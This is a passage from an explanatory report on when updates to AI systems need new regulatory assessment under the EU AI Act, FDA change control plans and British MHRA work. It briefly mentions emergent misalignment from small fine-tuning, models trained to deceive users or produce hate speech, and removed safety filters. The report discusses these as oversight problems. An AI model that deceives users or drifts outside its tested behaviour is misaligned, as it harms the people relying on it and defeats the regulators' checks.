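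Under the factors in the draft, a patch that fixes a security flaw in the robot's camera software would normally be routine, because it removes a risk and adds none. Moving the fall detector to the manufacturer's servers would be harder to defend as routine because it adds a connection, unless the manufacturer analysed that connection before sale.

One update can therefore raise the same security question under two laws. The July amendments reduce this overlap by treating a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act as also meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The company may still have to assess separately whether the new detector is accurate enough.

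### Changes to a recruitment system

CERRE applies the definition to an invented example in which a retailer buys software that screens job applications. The vendor has assessed the software for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a defined set of skills. Later, the retailer also uses it to evaluate staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a function that judges candidates from video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor didn't anticipate these changes in its assessment, because the purpose, data and functions have all changed. The retailer would then become the provider.

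CERRE then describes four smaller changes and leaves their outcome open. The definition gives fairly clear answers to some of them.

Suppose the retailer still ranks only outside applicants but extends the software to all its vacancies, from warehouse managers to accountants, without changing the code or data. The intended purpose includes the specific context of use, and the vendor assessed only entry-level shop jobs, so ranking accountants falls outside that purpose. This suggests a substantial modification. One could object that the definition requires "a change to an AI system", and the retailer changed only how it uses the system. CERRE thinks that moving from one listed high-risk use to another can be assumed to be substantial, but wants guidance on expansions within a single use, such as this one. Even if the objection succeeds, the retailer would still have a problem under Article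 26, which obliges deployers to follow the provider's instructions. Neither problem would arise if the vendor had described the purpose as "ranking job applicants".

Routine retraining is harder to judge in advance. The retailer's personnel department retrains the model on the past twelve months of applications, the same kind of data as before, but the new model may perform slightly differently for women and men, or for older and younger applicants. If the vendor planned for retraining and set limits on such differences, and the new model stays within them, the change is not substantial. Without a plan, the change is substantial if it affects compliance, and the retailer then becomes a provider. The retailer can only find out by testing the model on each group.

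Changing the scoring weights is probably the safest of the four. The retailer adjusts how much each skill counts and lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using controls that the vendor supplied and evidently expected customers to use. But the assessment covers only settings whose effects the vendor examined. If a customer can give nearly all the weight to uninterrupted employment, the software may start rejecting mothers who took time off, even though its code has not changed. The vendor could prevent this by limiting the controls to the range it tested.

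Replacing the general-purpose model inside a product with a newer one is the change most likely to be substantial. Accuracy is one of the high-risk requirements, so a significant change in the accuracy of the product's predictions affects compliance unless the vendor planned the replacement. When the vendor makes the replacement, it remains the provider and has to carry out the new assessment. It could hardly have tested a model that did not yet exist, but it may have specified in advance which tests any replacement must pass.

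The vendor also needs to know about the swap, and it may not if another company runs the model. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Since July, its text has explicitly mentioned suppliers of AI models. It is less clear whether such an agreement must require notice before every new version. CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies in the supply chain should tell each other about modifications.

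It can also be unclear when a change has happened. Suppose the vendor sends 5% of real applications to the new model to compare its rankings with those of the old one. According to CERRE, this could be development work, which is partly exempt from the Act, or it could be deployment of a modified system. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If it did, a vendor could call every release an experiment, and some applicants would miss out on a job because of a model that nobody had assessed. For high-risk systems, Article 60 separately allows such testing with a testing plan, registration, supervision and the informed consent of the people involved.

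### When an update degrades other systems

The definition looks at one system at a time. CERRE's hospital example shows what this can miss. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
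- System C watches for deterioration on the ward. It sets off an alarm sooner for high-risk patients and later for low-risk ones, to spare nurses from false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and decide on discharge, partly from C's estimates.

A's vendor recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B's and C's vendors tested their products with the old scores. Suppose A used to rate an 80-year-old patient as high-risk and now rates her as low-risk. The new rating may be correct, but C will wait longer before it raises an alarm, and nobody has tested whether that delay is safe for patients like her. D may then recommend sending her home too early.

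C has become less safe although its vendor changed nothing. Similarly, the emergency brake in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation became less effective when the driving program improved. In the hospital, the parts also belong to different companies, and A's vendor may not know that C exists.

The law offers only partial remedies. Written agreements with suppliers help if C's vendor buys the risk score from A's vendor, but here the hospital connected the two. Under Article 26(5), the hospital must monitor its high-risk systems. If it has reason to think that one of them presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The duty to inform and suspend applies only once someone has noticed a problem. CERRE does not say who should be responsible for the combination. The hospital is the only party certain to know how the systems are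 connected, so it seems the natural party to test them together after each update. It could do this only if A's vendor told it about the update and explained how the meaning of the scores had changed.

### Learning that the provider planned

Article 43(4) contains a special rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The system can therefore make these changes without a new assessment each time.

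For a fall detector that adapts to each home, the provider might allow adjustments to the furniture and lighting but not to new kinds of sensor data. It might also require the detector to keep recognising at least 95% of the falls in a fixed set of recordings, and to return to its original version if it doesn't. An assessor could then examine the learning procedure, the limits and the fallback without having to predict what each detector will learn. If a detector recognised only 90% of the falls, it would be outside the plan and the exemption would no longer apply.

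The exemption is only as strict as these limits. A statement such as "The system will improve through use" is too vague for an inspector to check. The provider also has to measure performance while the robots are in use. Otherwise, neither the provider nor an authority will know when a robot has crossed a limit. Even a good set of recordings may miss a decline in one home.

This rule applies only under the AI Act and does not by itself authorise a learning device under the EU's separate rules for medical devices.

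### Models that learn continually

The exemption assumes that a provider can say in advance what the system will learn. This is feasible for a fall detector but much less so for a general-purpose model that can pick up new tasks from whatever its users give it. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) considers how regulation would be affected if such models could permanently update themselves through everyday use. When he wrote in December 2025, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could do this robustly. Some products had limited versions of this ability. Several companies offered "memory" features that carried information about a user into later sessions, and the coding company Cursor updated one of its models several times a day.

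Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that many rules treat a model as a finished product. Continual learning could add abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack, or bring back biases that the developer had removed. An audit before release would not reveal either change. There would also be at least as many models as users, because each user's copy would develop differently.

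The test of substantial modification is difficult to apply to a model that learns continually. When a manufacturer releases an ordinary update, it can compare the new version with the old one before customers receive it. A continually learning model changes in tiny steps, each of which may be too small to affect compliance, and there is no release date to trigger a legal duty to compare versions. An authority could still save a copy of the model on any day and test it against the version that the provider first assessed.

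Regulators could create such an event by requiring tests at fixed intervals, much like the periodic check CERRE suggests for accumulated small updates, or after the model has processed a certain amount of new data. But a company could test only a sample of the copies, and would miss rare failures in the others. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring of individual copies, which would catch more failures but could expose what people do with them. He also suggests that regulators might control how developers allow their models to change. For example, a developer could let a model learn new facts while locking the part that refuses dangerous requests, if that proves technically possible.

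It would also be difficult to say who made the modification. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate, another company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through ordinary use. Under Article 25, the agent's firm might become the provider of a high-risk system without having decided to change anything, even though it would be the party least able to test the model. Wilf-Townsend describes this as a separation of control from expertise, because users would shape the model while the developer would still understand it best.

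He acknowledges that continual learning may never arrive, or may amount to little more than a better memory. The problem is still hypothetical for products with locked models. But an ordinary model updated several times a day already comes close to posing the same problem, because carefully assessing each version could take longer than the version lasts.

### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

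A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, usually has no first conformity assessment for a particular purpose, so there is no assessed version against which to judge a later change. EU law also distinguishes the model from the system built on it. The model is the trained mathematical object, and the system adds what people need to use it, such as an interface.

For systems, the decisive question is purpose. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg apply this strictly in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They argue that a company becomes a provider as soon as its personnel department runs a few applicants through ChatGPT for a first screening, even if people check the results. CERRE is less certain about staff who use a general assistant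 to summarise CVs or compare candidates' experience, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. The strict view is persuasive for screening, where the software influences who gets a job, but less so for a summary that a recruiter reads alongside the full CV.

CERRE adds a harder case, in which an AI agent with access to a company's systems starts comparing job applicants as part of a broader task. Nobody deployed it for recruitment, so it is unclear whose decision changed its purpose.

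For models, the question is when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. Article 25 covers only high-risk systems, but Recital 109 in the Act's preamble indicates that when a model is modified or fine-tuned, a provider's duties should be limited to the change. Hacker and Holweg argue that "provider" here must include companies that modify others' models. Otherwise a company could train a powerful chatbot on hate speech, and neither it nor the original developer would have to assess the result. They admit that only a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice could settle this.

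The Commission judges whether a change is significant mainly by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Its AI Office proposed that anyone who modifies a model should become a new provider if the modification uses at least a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines keep one third as an indicative criterion for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

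Suppose a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A modifier would need another 3 × 10²⁴ to reach a third of the original compute. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, typically uses far less. The AI Office's proposal had an additional rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk. A modifier that used 2 × 10²⁴ operations would stay below a third of the original compute, but it would still become a provider because its work took the total past that threshold, to 1.1 × 10²⁵. This rule prevents companies from avoiding the strictest duties by dividing the training among themselves.

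A company that knows how much compute the original developer used can work out its position with simple arithmetic. But compute measures the effort behind a change rather than its effect. Hacker and Holweg point to research on "emergent misalignment", in which a small amount of fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in unexpected ways. Other changes, such as connecting a model to a new collection of documents, removing a filter or rewriting its standing instructions, need no training, so the compute count stays at zero.

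### A test that adds consequences to compute

One alternative would be to treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified unless thorough tests show that its risks are materially unchanged. Hacker and Holweg consider this faithful to the Act but too burdensome for small companies. They instead propose combining the one-third compute threshold with what they call consequence scanning. A modifier that exceeds the threshold normally becomes a provider. A modifier that stays below it must still examine what could go wrong, and becomes a provider if the modification brings major risks.

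The scan draws on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. Some of Hacker and Holweg's cases are straightforward. Letting a model search an ordinary company archive is not a substantial modification, but letting it search the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably is. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data is usually harmless, but fine-tuning on news reports of criminal accusations is a substantial modification even if it uses little compute, because the model may start to accuse innocent people. New standing instructions are normally a minor change, unless they tell the model to produce hate speech or deceive its users.

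A model that helps factory workers maintain heavy machinery might look up an outdated manual and give advice that could get someone killed. Even then, Hacker and Holweg would not treat the company that modified it as a new model provider, because the mistake lies in the choice of documents and tests of the model would not find it. They leave such errors to liability law and the rules for high-risk systems. This division is reasonable, but it means that a severe risk is not enough to make a company a new model provider. The company also has to judge whether a provider's duties would help prevent the harm, which takes more legal and technical skill than "scanning" suggests.

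Emergent misalignment is also a problem for Hacker and Holweg's own test. A company that thinks through the likely consequences of its data may miss surprising bad behaviour, and would have to test the modified model to find it. Elsewhere in the paper, Hacker and Holweg recommend that developers test the original model in general conditions and modifiers test the adapted one in its actual setting. Comparing the two versions on the same dangerous tasks would make the scan more reliable, but would bring back some of the cost they wanted to avoid.

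They would also treat a modification as insubstantial if it lowers several risks and raises only one, provided that the lowered risks matter most for the intended purpose. This avoids penalising updates that are beneficial overall, but the gains and losses may fall on different people. For example, a recruitment model could become more accurate for most applicants and less accurate for disabled ones. Offsetting risks in this way is easier to accept when the same people experience both the gains and the losses.

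### Fixed rules, judgement and broad purposes

A compute threshold works better as a reason to examine a modification than as a reason to ignore one. A company that has used a third of the original compute has probably made something different enough to deserve attention, but one that has used a thousandth may have done so too, and the compute figure alone is not enough to tell. This favours the Oxford design, in which passing the threshold can bring a company under the rules but staying below it does not guarantee an exemption.

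Case-by-case judgement follows risk more closely, but two competent lawyers may disagree about the same update. CERRE fears that companies will stop improving their products if they cannot tell whether an improvement requires a new assessment. That is plausible, though its paper offers no measurements. CERRE's members include companies with an interest in lighter rules, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. The American approvals that Wu and colleagues studied also suggest that companies have other reasons not to update a model.

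Examples could reduce the uncertainty without replacing judgement. CERRE recommends lists of changes that normally do and do not count as significant, as in EU guidance on medical device software, which combines examples with a flowchart. CERRE also recommends that companies check separately for changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the human oversight. This would catch a company that keeps the same model but removes the person who reviewed the results.

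The European Commission plans to publish guidelines on substantial modification, and others on responsibilities along the supply chain, in 2026, according to its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. CERRE was still waiting for them in June, and they had apparently not appeared by early December. Until they do, the guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act is the closest model for software updates, but it deals with cybersecurity and does not establish how much a change in accuracy or fairness matters.

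Even with better guidance, providers would still benefit from stating a broad purpose at the start. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice for the provider. A vendor that assesses its software for "ranking job applicants" can later make a large change, such as extending it from shop assistants to surgeons, without a new assessment, whereas a more careful vendor that named only shop jobs would need one.

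In principle, a vendor that claims its software can rank all applicants should have to show that it works for all of them, which requires more data and testing than a narrower claim would. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification apply a similar idea to general-purpose systems. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses will be treated as intending those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

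Among the listed high-risk uses, the European Union's July amendments provide for independent assessment bodies only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. A vendor of recruitment software therefore decides both how broadly to describe its product and whether the evidence supports that description, and an authority may not check either decision until the software is in use. This would be less of a weakness if providers had to list the jobs, groups and conditions they had tested, and if only changes within that list counted as foreseen.

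## Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device can ask the FDA to approve specific future changes at the same time as the device. It submits a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes and the tests that each must pass. The manufacturer can then make a listed change without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022.

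The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is the main guide to writing such a plan. A plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA kept these parts when it reissued the guide in August 2025. Plans are optional, and the recommendations are not binding. Plans cover only changes that would otherwise need a new application, broadly those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer can make smaller changes without a plan if it documents them under its quality system, the internal procedures that govern design, testing and record-keeping.

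### The three parts of a plan

In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "improve the algorithm" would be too vague. Suitable changes include retraining a model on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the product is approved for, once enough data on them exist.

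The manufacturer also states whether each change will reach every device or only those at a particular hospital, and whether a person will review it or the software will make it automatically. A plan can therefore cover a device that learns during use. The FDA says it will consider automatic changes in light of the device's risks, and suggests limiting how far they can go. American manufacturers therefore have less reason than before to switch learning off. A plan can also allow separate versions for each site, as Wu and colleagues proposed. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular condition, and installs the new version only at the hospitals concerned.

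The modification protocol covers four subjects. The manufacturer explains how it will collect data and keep the test cases away from its developers. It specifies which parts of the model it may retrain and when. It states how it will measure performance and what result counts as a pass. It also describes how it will deliver the update, inform users and monitor the outcome. The FDA suggests a table that links each planned change to its methods, so that a reviewer can see at once if a change has no test.

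In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together. Suppose the home-care robot is a medical device, and its plan includes a more sensitive fall detector and a faster arm. Each change may be acceptable alone, but together they could make the robot lunge at a woman who has only bent down to tie her shoe.

Regulators elsewhere are adopting the same structure. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which describes the same three parts. The forum asks for acceptance limits that are quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. But each country still decides which changes to accept, and some may not accept plans at all. A manufacturer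 could release an update immediately in one country but have to wait for approval in another, leaving two versions in use in the meantime.

### Changes that fall outside the plan

A plan cannot change a device's intended use. The FDA also expects the "indications for use", meaning the condition and the patients the device is for, to stay the same in nearly all cases, because it could hardly judge in advance whether a device would be safe for a new purpose. In one of its hypothetical examples, a manufacturer has a plan for retraining an intensive-care monitor, which raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, on more data. The retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application before it can claim this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

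A listed change also falls outside the plan if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer might be unable to use the reference standard it specified, which is the method for establishing the right answer in each test case. If it uses another, it has to apply again, even though the plan allowed the retraining. This is strict, but a company that could choose its reference standard after seeing the results could make almost any model pass.

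If a new version misses its limits, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the version. It may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan, for example because some image files were corrupted. The manufacturer conducts this investigation itself, and a second attempt makes a harmful version more likely to pass. A harmful version with a 5% chance of passing one test has nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of two.

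Releasing a significant change outside the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under American law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or a court injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too (see the law firm Ballard Spahr's 2025 summary of the August version). If the FDA and the manufacturer cannot agree on a plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and still obtain approval for the device. The EU's exemption for planned learning is similar, but an American plan always needs the regulator's agreement.

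### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers have used this option so far. A 2025 notice alongside Medtech Insight's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* reported around 107 devices with authorised plans. Even if all of them contained AI, that would be less than 9% of the 1,200 or more AI devices on the FDA's July 2025 list. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues also found that most manufacturers of AI devices had no plan, which they called a "missed opportunity". The consultancy IntuitionLabs cites 33 authorisations from a review of 1995 to 2024, apparently the same study. The counts of 107 and 33 cover different periods and possibly different kinds of device, so they do not give a reliable growth rate.

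The contents of the plans are harder to find out. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance a new version must reach, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. An outsider may therefore learn that a device can change but not how much worse it could become. The 2025 count included PathAI's AISight Dx, a system for managing digital pathology images. A plan for such a product may have more to do with compatible equipment than with retraining a model.

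The numbers may be low partly because plans are most useful for retraining, whereas the manufacturers in Wu and colleagues' study mostly went back to the FDA to add functions, which a plan seldom allows. The extra work may be another reason. IMDRF acknowledges that a plan makes the first application more complex for both the manufacturer and the regulator, and the manufacturer has to do this work before it knows which changes it will want.

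### Retraining a skin-lesion tool

A hypothetical tool helps family doctors decide which patients to refer urgently for suspected skin cancer. The doctor photographs the lesion, and the software marks it as urgent or routine. The original version has a sensitivity of 92%, meaning it marks 92% of cancers as urgent. Its sensitivity is 90% among patients with dark skin. The manufacturer and the FDA agree on the following plan.

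| Element | Terms of the plan |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the existing model on new photographs from the approved camera, for the same patients and users |
| Trigger for retraining | 5,000 new photographs with a confirmed diagnosis, or a measured sensitivity below 90% |
| Test data | Photographs from clinics that supplied no training data, including 1,000 cancers, 300 of them in patients with dark skin |
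| Overall limit | 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 90% |
| Subgroup limit | 95% confidence that sensitivity in patients with dark skin is at least 85% |
| False alarms | At most 2 percentage points more harmless lesions marked as urgent than with the original version |
| Rollback | Return to the previous version if sensitivity falls below 88% in at least 300 confirmed cancers after release |

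After a year, the manufacturer has 5,000 new photographs and retrains the model. The new version detects 940 of the 1,000 cancers in the test, or 94%, which easily meets the overall limit. But it detects only 258 of the 300 cancers in patients with dark skin, or 86%. Although this is above the limit of 85%, the version fails because, with only 300 cases, the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that the true figure is at least about 82%. The problem does not show in the overall score because sensitivity for all other patients had risen from about 93% to 97%.

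The manufacturer records the failure and keeps the old version in use. It then collects more photographs of dark skin, trains another version and tests it on a fresh set of the same size. This version also detects 94% of all cancers, and 273 of the 300 (91%) in patients with dark skin. The manufacturer can be 95% confident that the true figure for this group is at least about 88%. False alarms have not increased, so the manufacturer releases the update and gives doctors the new figures. If it had reused the old test photographs, its developers could have learned from the first result which cases to work on, and the score would have been weaker evidence of how the product performs on new patients. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

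The subgroup limit works only if the manufacturer has enough cases. If the test set had contained just 50 cancers in patients with dark skin, a version that found 46 of them, or 92%, would still have failed, because the manufacturer could have been 95% confident only that it finds at least about 83% of such cancers. A better version would then stay off the market for lack of data. The manufacturer could accept a looser limit, look for cases abroad, or stop offering the tool for patients with dark skin, though all three have obvious drawbacks.

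Six months after release, clinics have confirmed 400 cancers among patients the tool had assessed. It had marked only 344 of them (86%) as urgent, so the manufacturer restores the previous version. This safeguard works slowly because patients whose lesions the tool marked as routine may not have a biopsy for months, and the cancers it missed are therefore the last to appear in the figures. The tool's true sensitivity had probably been below 86% for some time.

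The FDA's recommendations give the example of a similar skin-lesion tool, with a plan for running it on more smartphones. The manufacturer may add any phone whose camera meets the plan's minimum specification, provided the tool performs as well on it. The manufacturer would need to submit a new application to use a thermographic camera, which records heat. It would also need one for a version that patients use without a doctor, because nobody has assessed the risks of that use.

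### The British workshop of February 2026

British law does not yet formally provide for change control plans, although the country's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, supports their use. On 11 February 2026, the MHRA invited people from companies, the National Health Service (NHS), universities and other regulators to try out the idea on real products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* summarises their discussion and states that it is not the agency's policy. The workshop did not measure anything, so the delegates' conclusions are informed opinions.

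The delegates first discussed a draft MHRA flowchart for deciding whether a change is significant. It has three stages:

1. **Intended purpose.** Does the change alter what the device is for, who uses it, on whom, or where? The delegates agreed that extending a tool from adults to children would probably be significant, and most thought the same of moving it from professionals to the public. They were concerned that a broad purpose, such as use on "all patients", would conceal changes that matter.
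2. **Product and model.** What has changed in the data, the model, the interface or the human supervision? More training data from patients already covered might not be significant, whereas a small change to the screen could be, for example if it shifts how a decimal point appears.
3. **Impact.** How does the change affect risk, and what should the regulator do about it? The delegates wanted a range of responses, from full reassessment to a targeted review, but disagreed about how often the regulator should be involved.

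At the second stage, the delegates also felt that a plan should not cover any change the manufacturer cannot adequately monitor. This would exclude many changes that seem harmless, but nobody has yet defined how much monitoring is enough.

They then considered three products. DeepX AI's Dermosight helps assess suspected skin cancers in pharmacies, with a clinician involved in each decision. NHS Safe Summarisation uses a large language model to summarise patients' notes for clinicians. Eye2Gene, which is still at the research stage, combines retinal scans with genetic data to help identify inherited eye diseases.

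Dermosight has the same data problem as the hypothetical tool above. British datasets contain few images of dark skin, and performing reliably across groups may require ten times as much data as the country can supply. The company wanted a plan that would let it correct known gaps as data became available, possibly using foreign or synthetic images. The delegates supported such planned retraining in principle, but warned that synthetic images could amplify existing bias.

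The summarisation tool was harder to fit into a plan because its behaviour depends on the underlying model, the instructions it receives, the documents it can consult and the software that controls it. The delegates thought that a plan could cover small refinements to the instructions if the manufacturer documented them and performance stayed within limits. Adding trusted documents would probably need a structured evaluation. The delegates considered switching to another version of the underlying model riskier, and in most cases outside what a plan could cover. This is a problem for a manufacturer that rents its model from another company, because if the supplier withdraws the old version, the manufacturer needs a replacement by then, whether or not the regulator has finished its review.

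A language model can summarise the same notes differently each time, so a manufacturer testing a new version has to measure how often its summaries contain invented facts, leave out something clinically relevant or emphasise the wrong thing. Checking that the output matches the old version's is not enough. A second AI system can do some of this checking, but the delegates pointed out that it may have the same blind spots as the first.

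The tool's main safeguard is that a clinician reviews every summary and can edit it. The delegates doubted that this would remain effective, because people check less carefully once they trust a system. A manufacturer could watch for shorter review times or less feedback, but these signs are ambiguous. A clinician who spends 20 seconds on a summary instead of 60 may have become careless or learned where to look. The delegates suggested treating a decline in human review as a change that somebody has to manage, even if the software stays the same. A manufacturer that tests only the model would miss such a decline.

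They also wanted plans to specify when a manufacturer must return to an earlier version, how it will track versions and how it will tell users. The fallback could be a previous model, a different AI product or no AI at all. Going without AI may be unrealistic once a hospital has reorganised its staffing and routines around the tool. If a ward no longer has anyone with time to write summaries, switching the tool off creates a new risk. The FDA's recommendations are less demanding and only include a question about whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for rollback, if applicable.

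Eye2Gene's developers expect to add more genes to the tool. As they do, a fixed set of test cases will become less representative of what the tool does. Replacing the test set would solve that problem but make scores before and after the replacement hard to compare. One remedy would be to run the old and new versions of the tool on both test sets at the changeover, but for rare diseases there may not be enough patients to build a second set.

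### How small approved changes add up

A product can deteriorate through a series of updates that each look acceptable. Suppose a plan allows each version of a skin-lesion tool to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before. After five updates, sensitivity could have fallen from 92% to 82%, even though every update passed. Comparing each version with the original instead would limit the total permitted loss to 2 points, however many updates the manufacturer releases.

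Comparing a new version only with the original has a different weakness, because it can allow later updates to undo earlier improvements. If updates have raised sensitivity to 97%, a later version with 90% would still pass. Doctors used to a tool that missed 3 cancers in 100 would then have one that missed 10. The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the current version, which addresses both problems.

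A harmful update can still pass its test by chance. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing and a manufacturer submits 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, provided the tests are independent. A competent manufacturer is unlikely to produce 20 harmful updates in a row, and if only two of the 20 are harmful, the chance is about 10%. But the manufacturer does not know beforehand which updates are harmful. To keep the risk at 5% even if all 20 are, it would have to reduce the chance of a false pass to about 0.26% per test. Doing this without making good updates less likely to pass takes roughly twice as many test cases.

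In drug trials, a new drug often only has to be not much worse than an existing one, so a series of approvals can gradually lower the standard. Statisticians call this "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) applies the idea to updates of medical AI. It uses simulations to compare rules for a hypothetical automatic procedure that approves or rejects each proposed version by a statistical test.

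Some rules were simple ones that a regulator might plausibly choose, with no guarantee about errors over the whole series. Bio-creep occurred regularly under these rules. Two other rules controlled errors across the series, aACP-BAC by limiting the number of bad approvals and aACP-BABR by limiting their proportion. A limit on the number makes sense for a product with few updates but becomes very restrictive after hundreds, whereas a proportional limit leaves more room as good updates accumulate. Both rules controlled bio-creep and were still nearly as able to approve beneficial changes as the simple rules.

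This shows that a regulator can allow frequent updates and still protect against gradual decline, at least under the conditions of the simulation. One condition is that the data come from the same source and the same kind of patients throughout. A follow-up study, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that the guarantees no longer hold when the data shift over time, and looks for approval rules that can handle such shifts. This limitation is serious because changes in patients or equipment are a main reason for retraining a model. The study also notes that developers may use past results when they design the next update, so successive versions are not independent attempts.

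Some cumulative changes do not appear in accuracy figures. In the discussion of Dermosight, the British delegates worried that small adjustments to how a tool presents its results could gradually lead clinicians to rely less on their own judgement. They wanted plans to track successive updates and specify when their combined effect requires a new assessment. For the skin-lesion tool, this could mean a full review after every fifth update, including a check of how often doctors overrule the software. The number five would be arbitrary, but a fixed interval is easier to enforce than a duty to notice when updates have substantially changed the product.

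### The objection to approval by equivalence

The same kind of decline can occur from one company's product to another's. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called the "predicate". Of the 1,614 entries IntuitionLabs counted on the FDA's list of AI devices in September 2026, 96.2% had used this route. If the test at each step tolerates a small loss in performance, the last device in a long chain can perform well below the first.

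Change control plans could have made this worse by letting a competitor claim equivalence to a device that its manufacturer had updated many times without new FDA review. Congress therefore required competitors to compare their device with the predicate as it was before any changes under its plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. This rule does not prevent a chain of separately cleared devices.

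Critics argue that the whole approach is unsuitable for AI. Two programs with the same average accuracy can fail on different patients, whereas two bone screws of the same shape and material will probably fail in similar ways. Equivalence to an earlier device is also weak evidence of benefit if nobody has shown that the earlier device helped patients. A study by Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues found that only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, and that 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time (HealthDay, 2026). A general-purpose language model that can answer almost any medical question may also have no meaningful predecessor.

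Some of the critics want separate legislation. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create specific rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He argues that these models should be neither unregulated nor subject to the rules for commercial devices. A hospital knows its patients and can monitor its own model closely, which supports his case. But its patients face much the same risks from a bad update as they would from a commercial product, so lighter review before use would need equally good testing afterwards.

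Defenders of device law can reply that the FDA examines more than equivalence. If a new device differs technically from its predicate, the FDA can ask for performance data and must consider whether the differences raise new questions of safety. It has separate routes for devices without a predicate and for the highest-risk devices. The shortage of clinical evidence is a good reason to demand more of it, but the FDA could do that and still compare devices with earlier products. Lawmakers introduced change control plans by amending device law, which suggests that they can adapt it to software without replacing it.

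This reply is convincing for a narrow product. The skin-lesion tool has one task, a known group of patients and a right answer for each photograph, so the FDA can judge it on its own results and use the predicate as a minimum standard. The reply is much less convincing for a language model that summarises notes, answers questions and suggests treatments, because no list of tests covers everything a doctor might ask of it.

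The FDA seems to accept that such products need a different approach. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the discussion paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. The discussion paper raises the possibility of assessing these devices by their competencies before sale. It also covers master files for underlying models, which are confidential technical records that a supplier deposits with the FDA and that device makers can then refer to. Master files could help a manufacturer that has to replace its model but does not have the supplier's technical information.

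The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would bring useful products to patients sooner, but it would be a bad trade-off for failures that nobody is likely to notice. If an AI-generated summary of a patient's notes leaves out an allergy, and the doctor does not check the full notes, the omission may be discovered only after the patient has a reaction.

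## Approving the manufacturer's update process

When the first car of a model leaves the factory, the carmaker cannot list every software update the model will need, so a predetermined change control plan would cover only some of them. No authority has the staff to test every release. Vehicle regulators have therefore started to assess the company as well as the car. They examine how the company decides what to change, tests the result and learns of failures, and then let it run that process under limited supervision.

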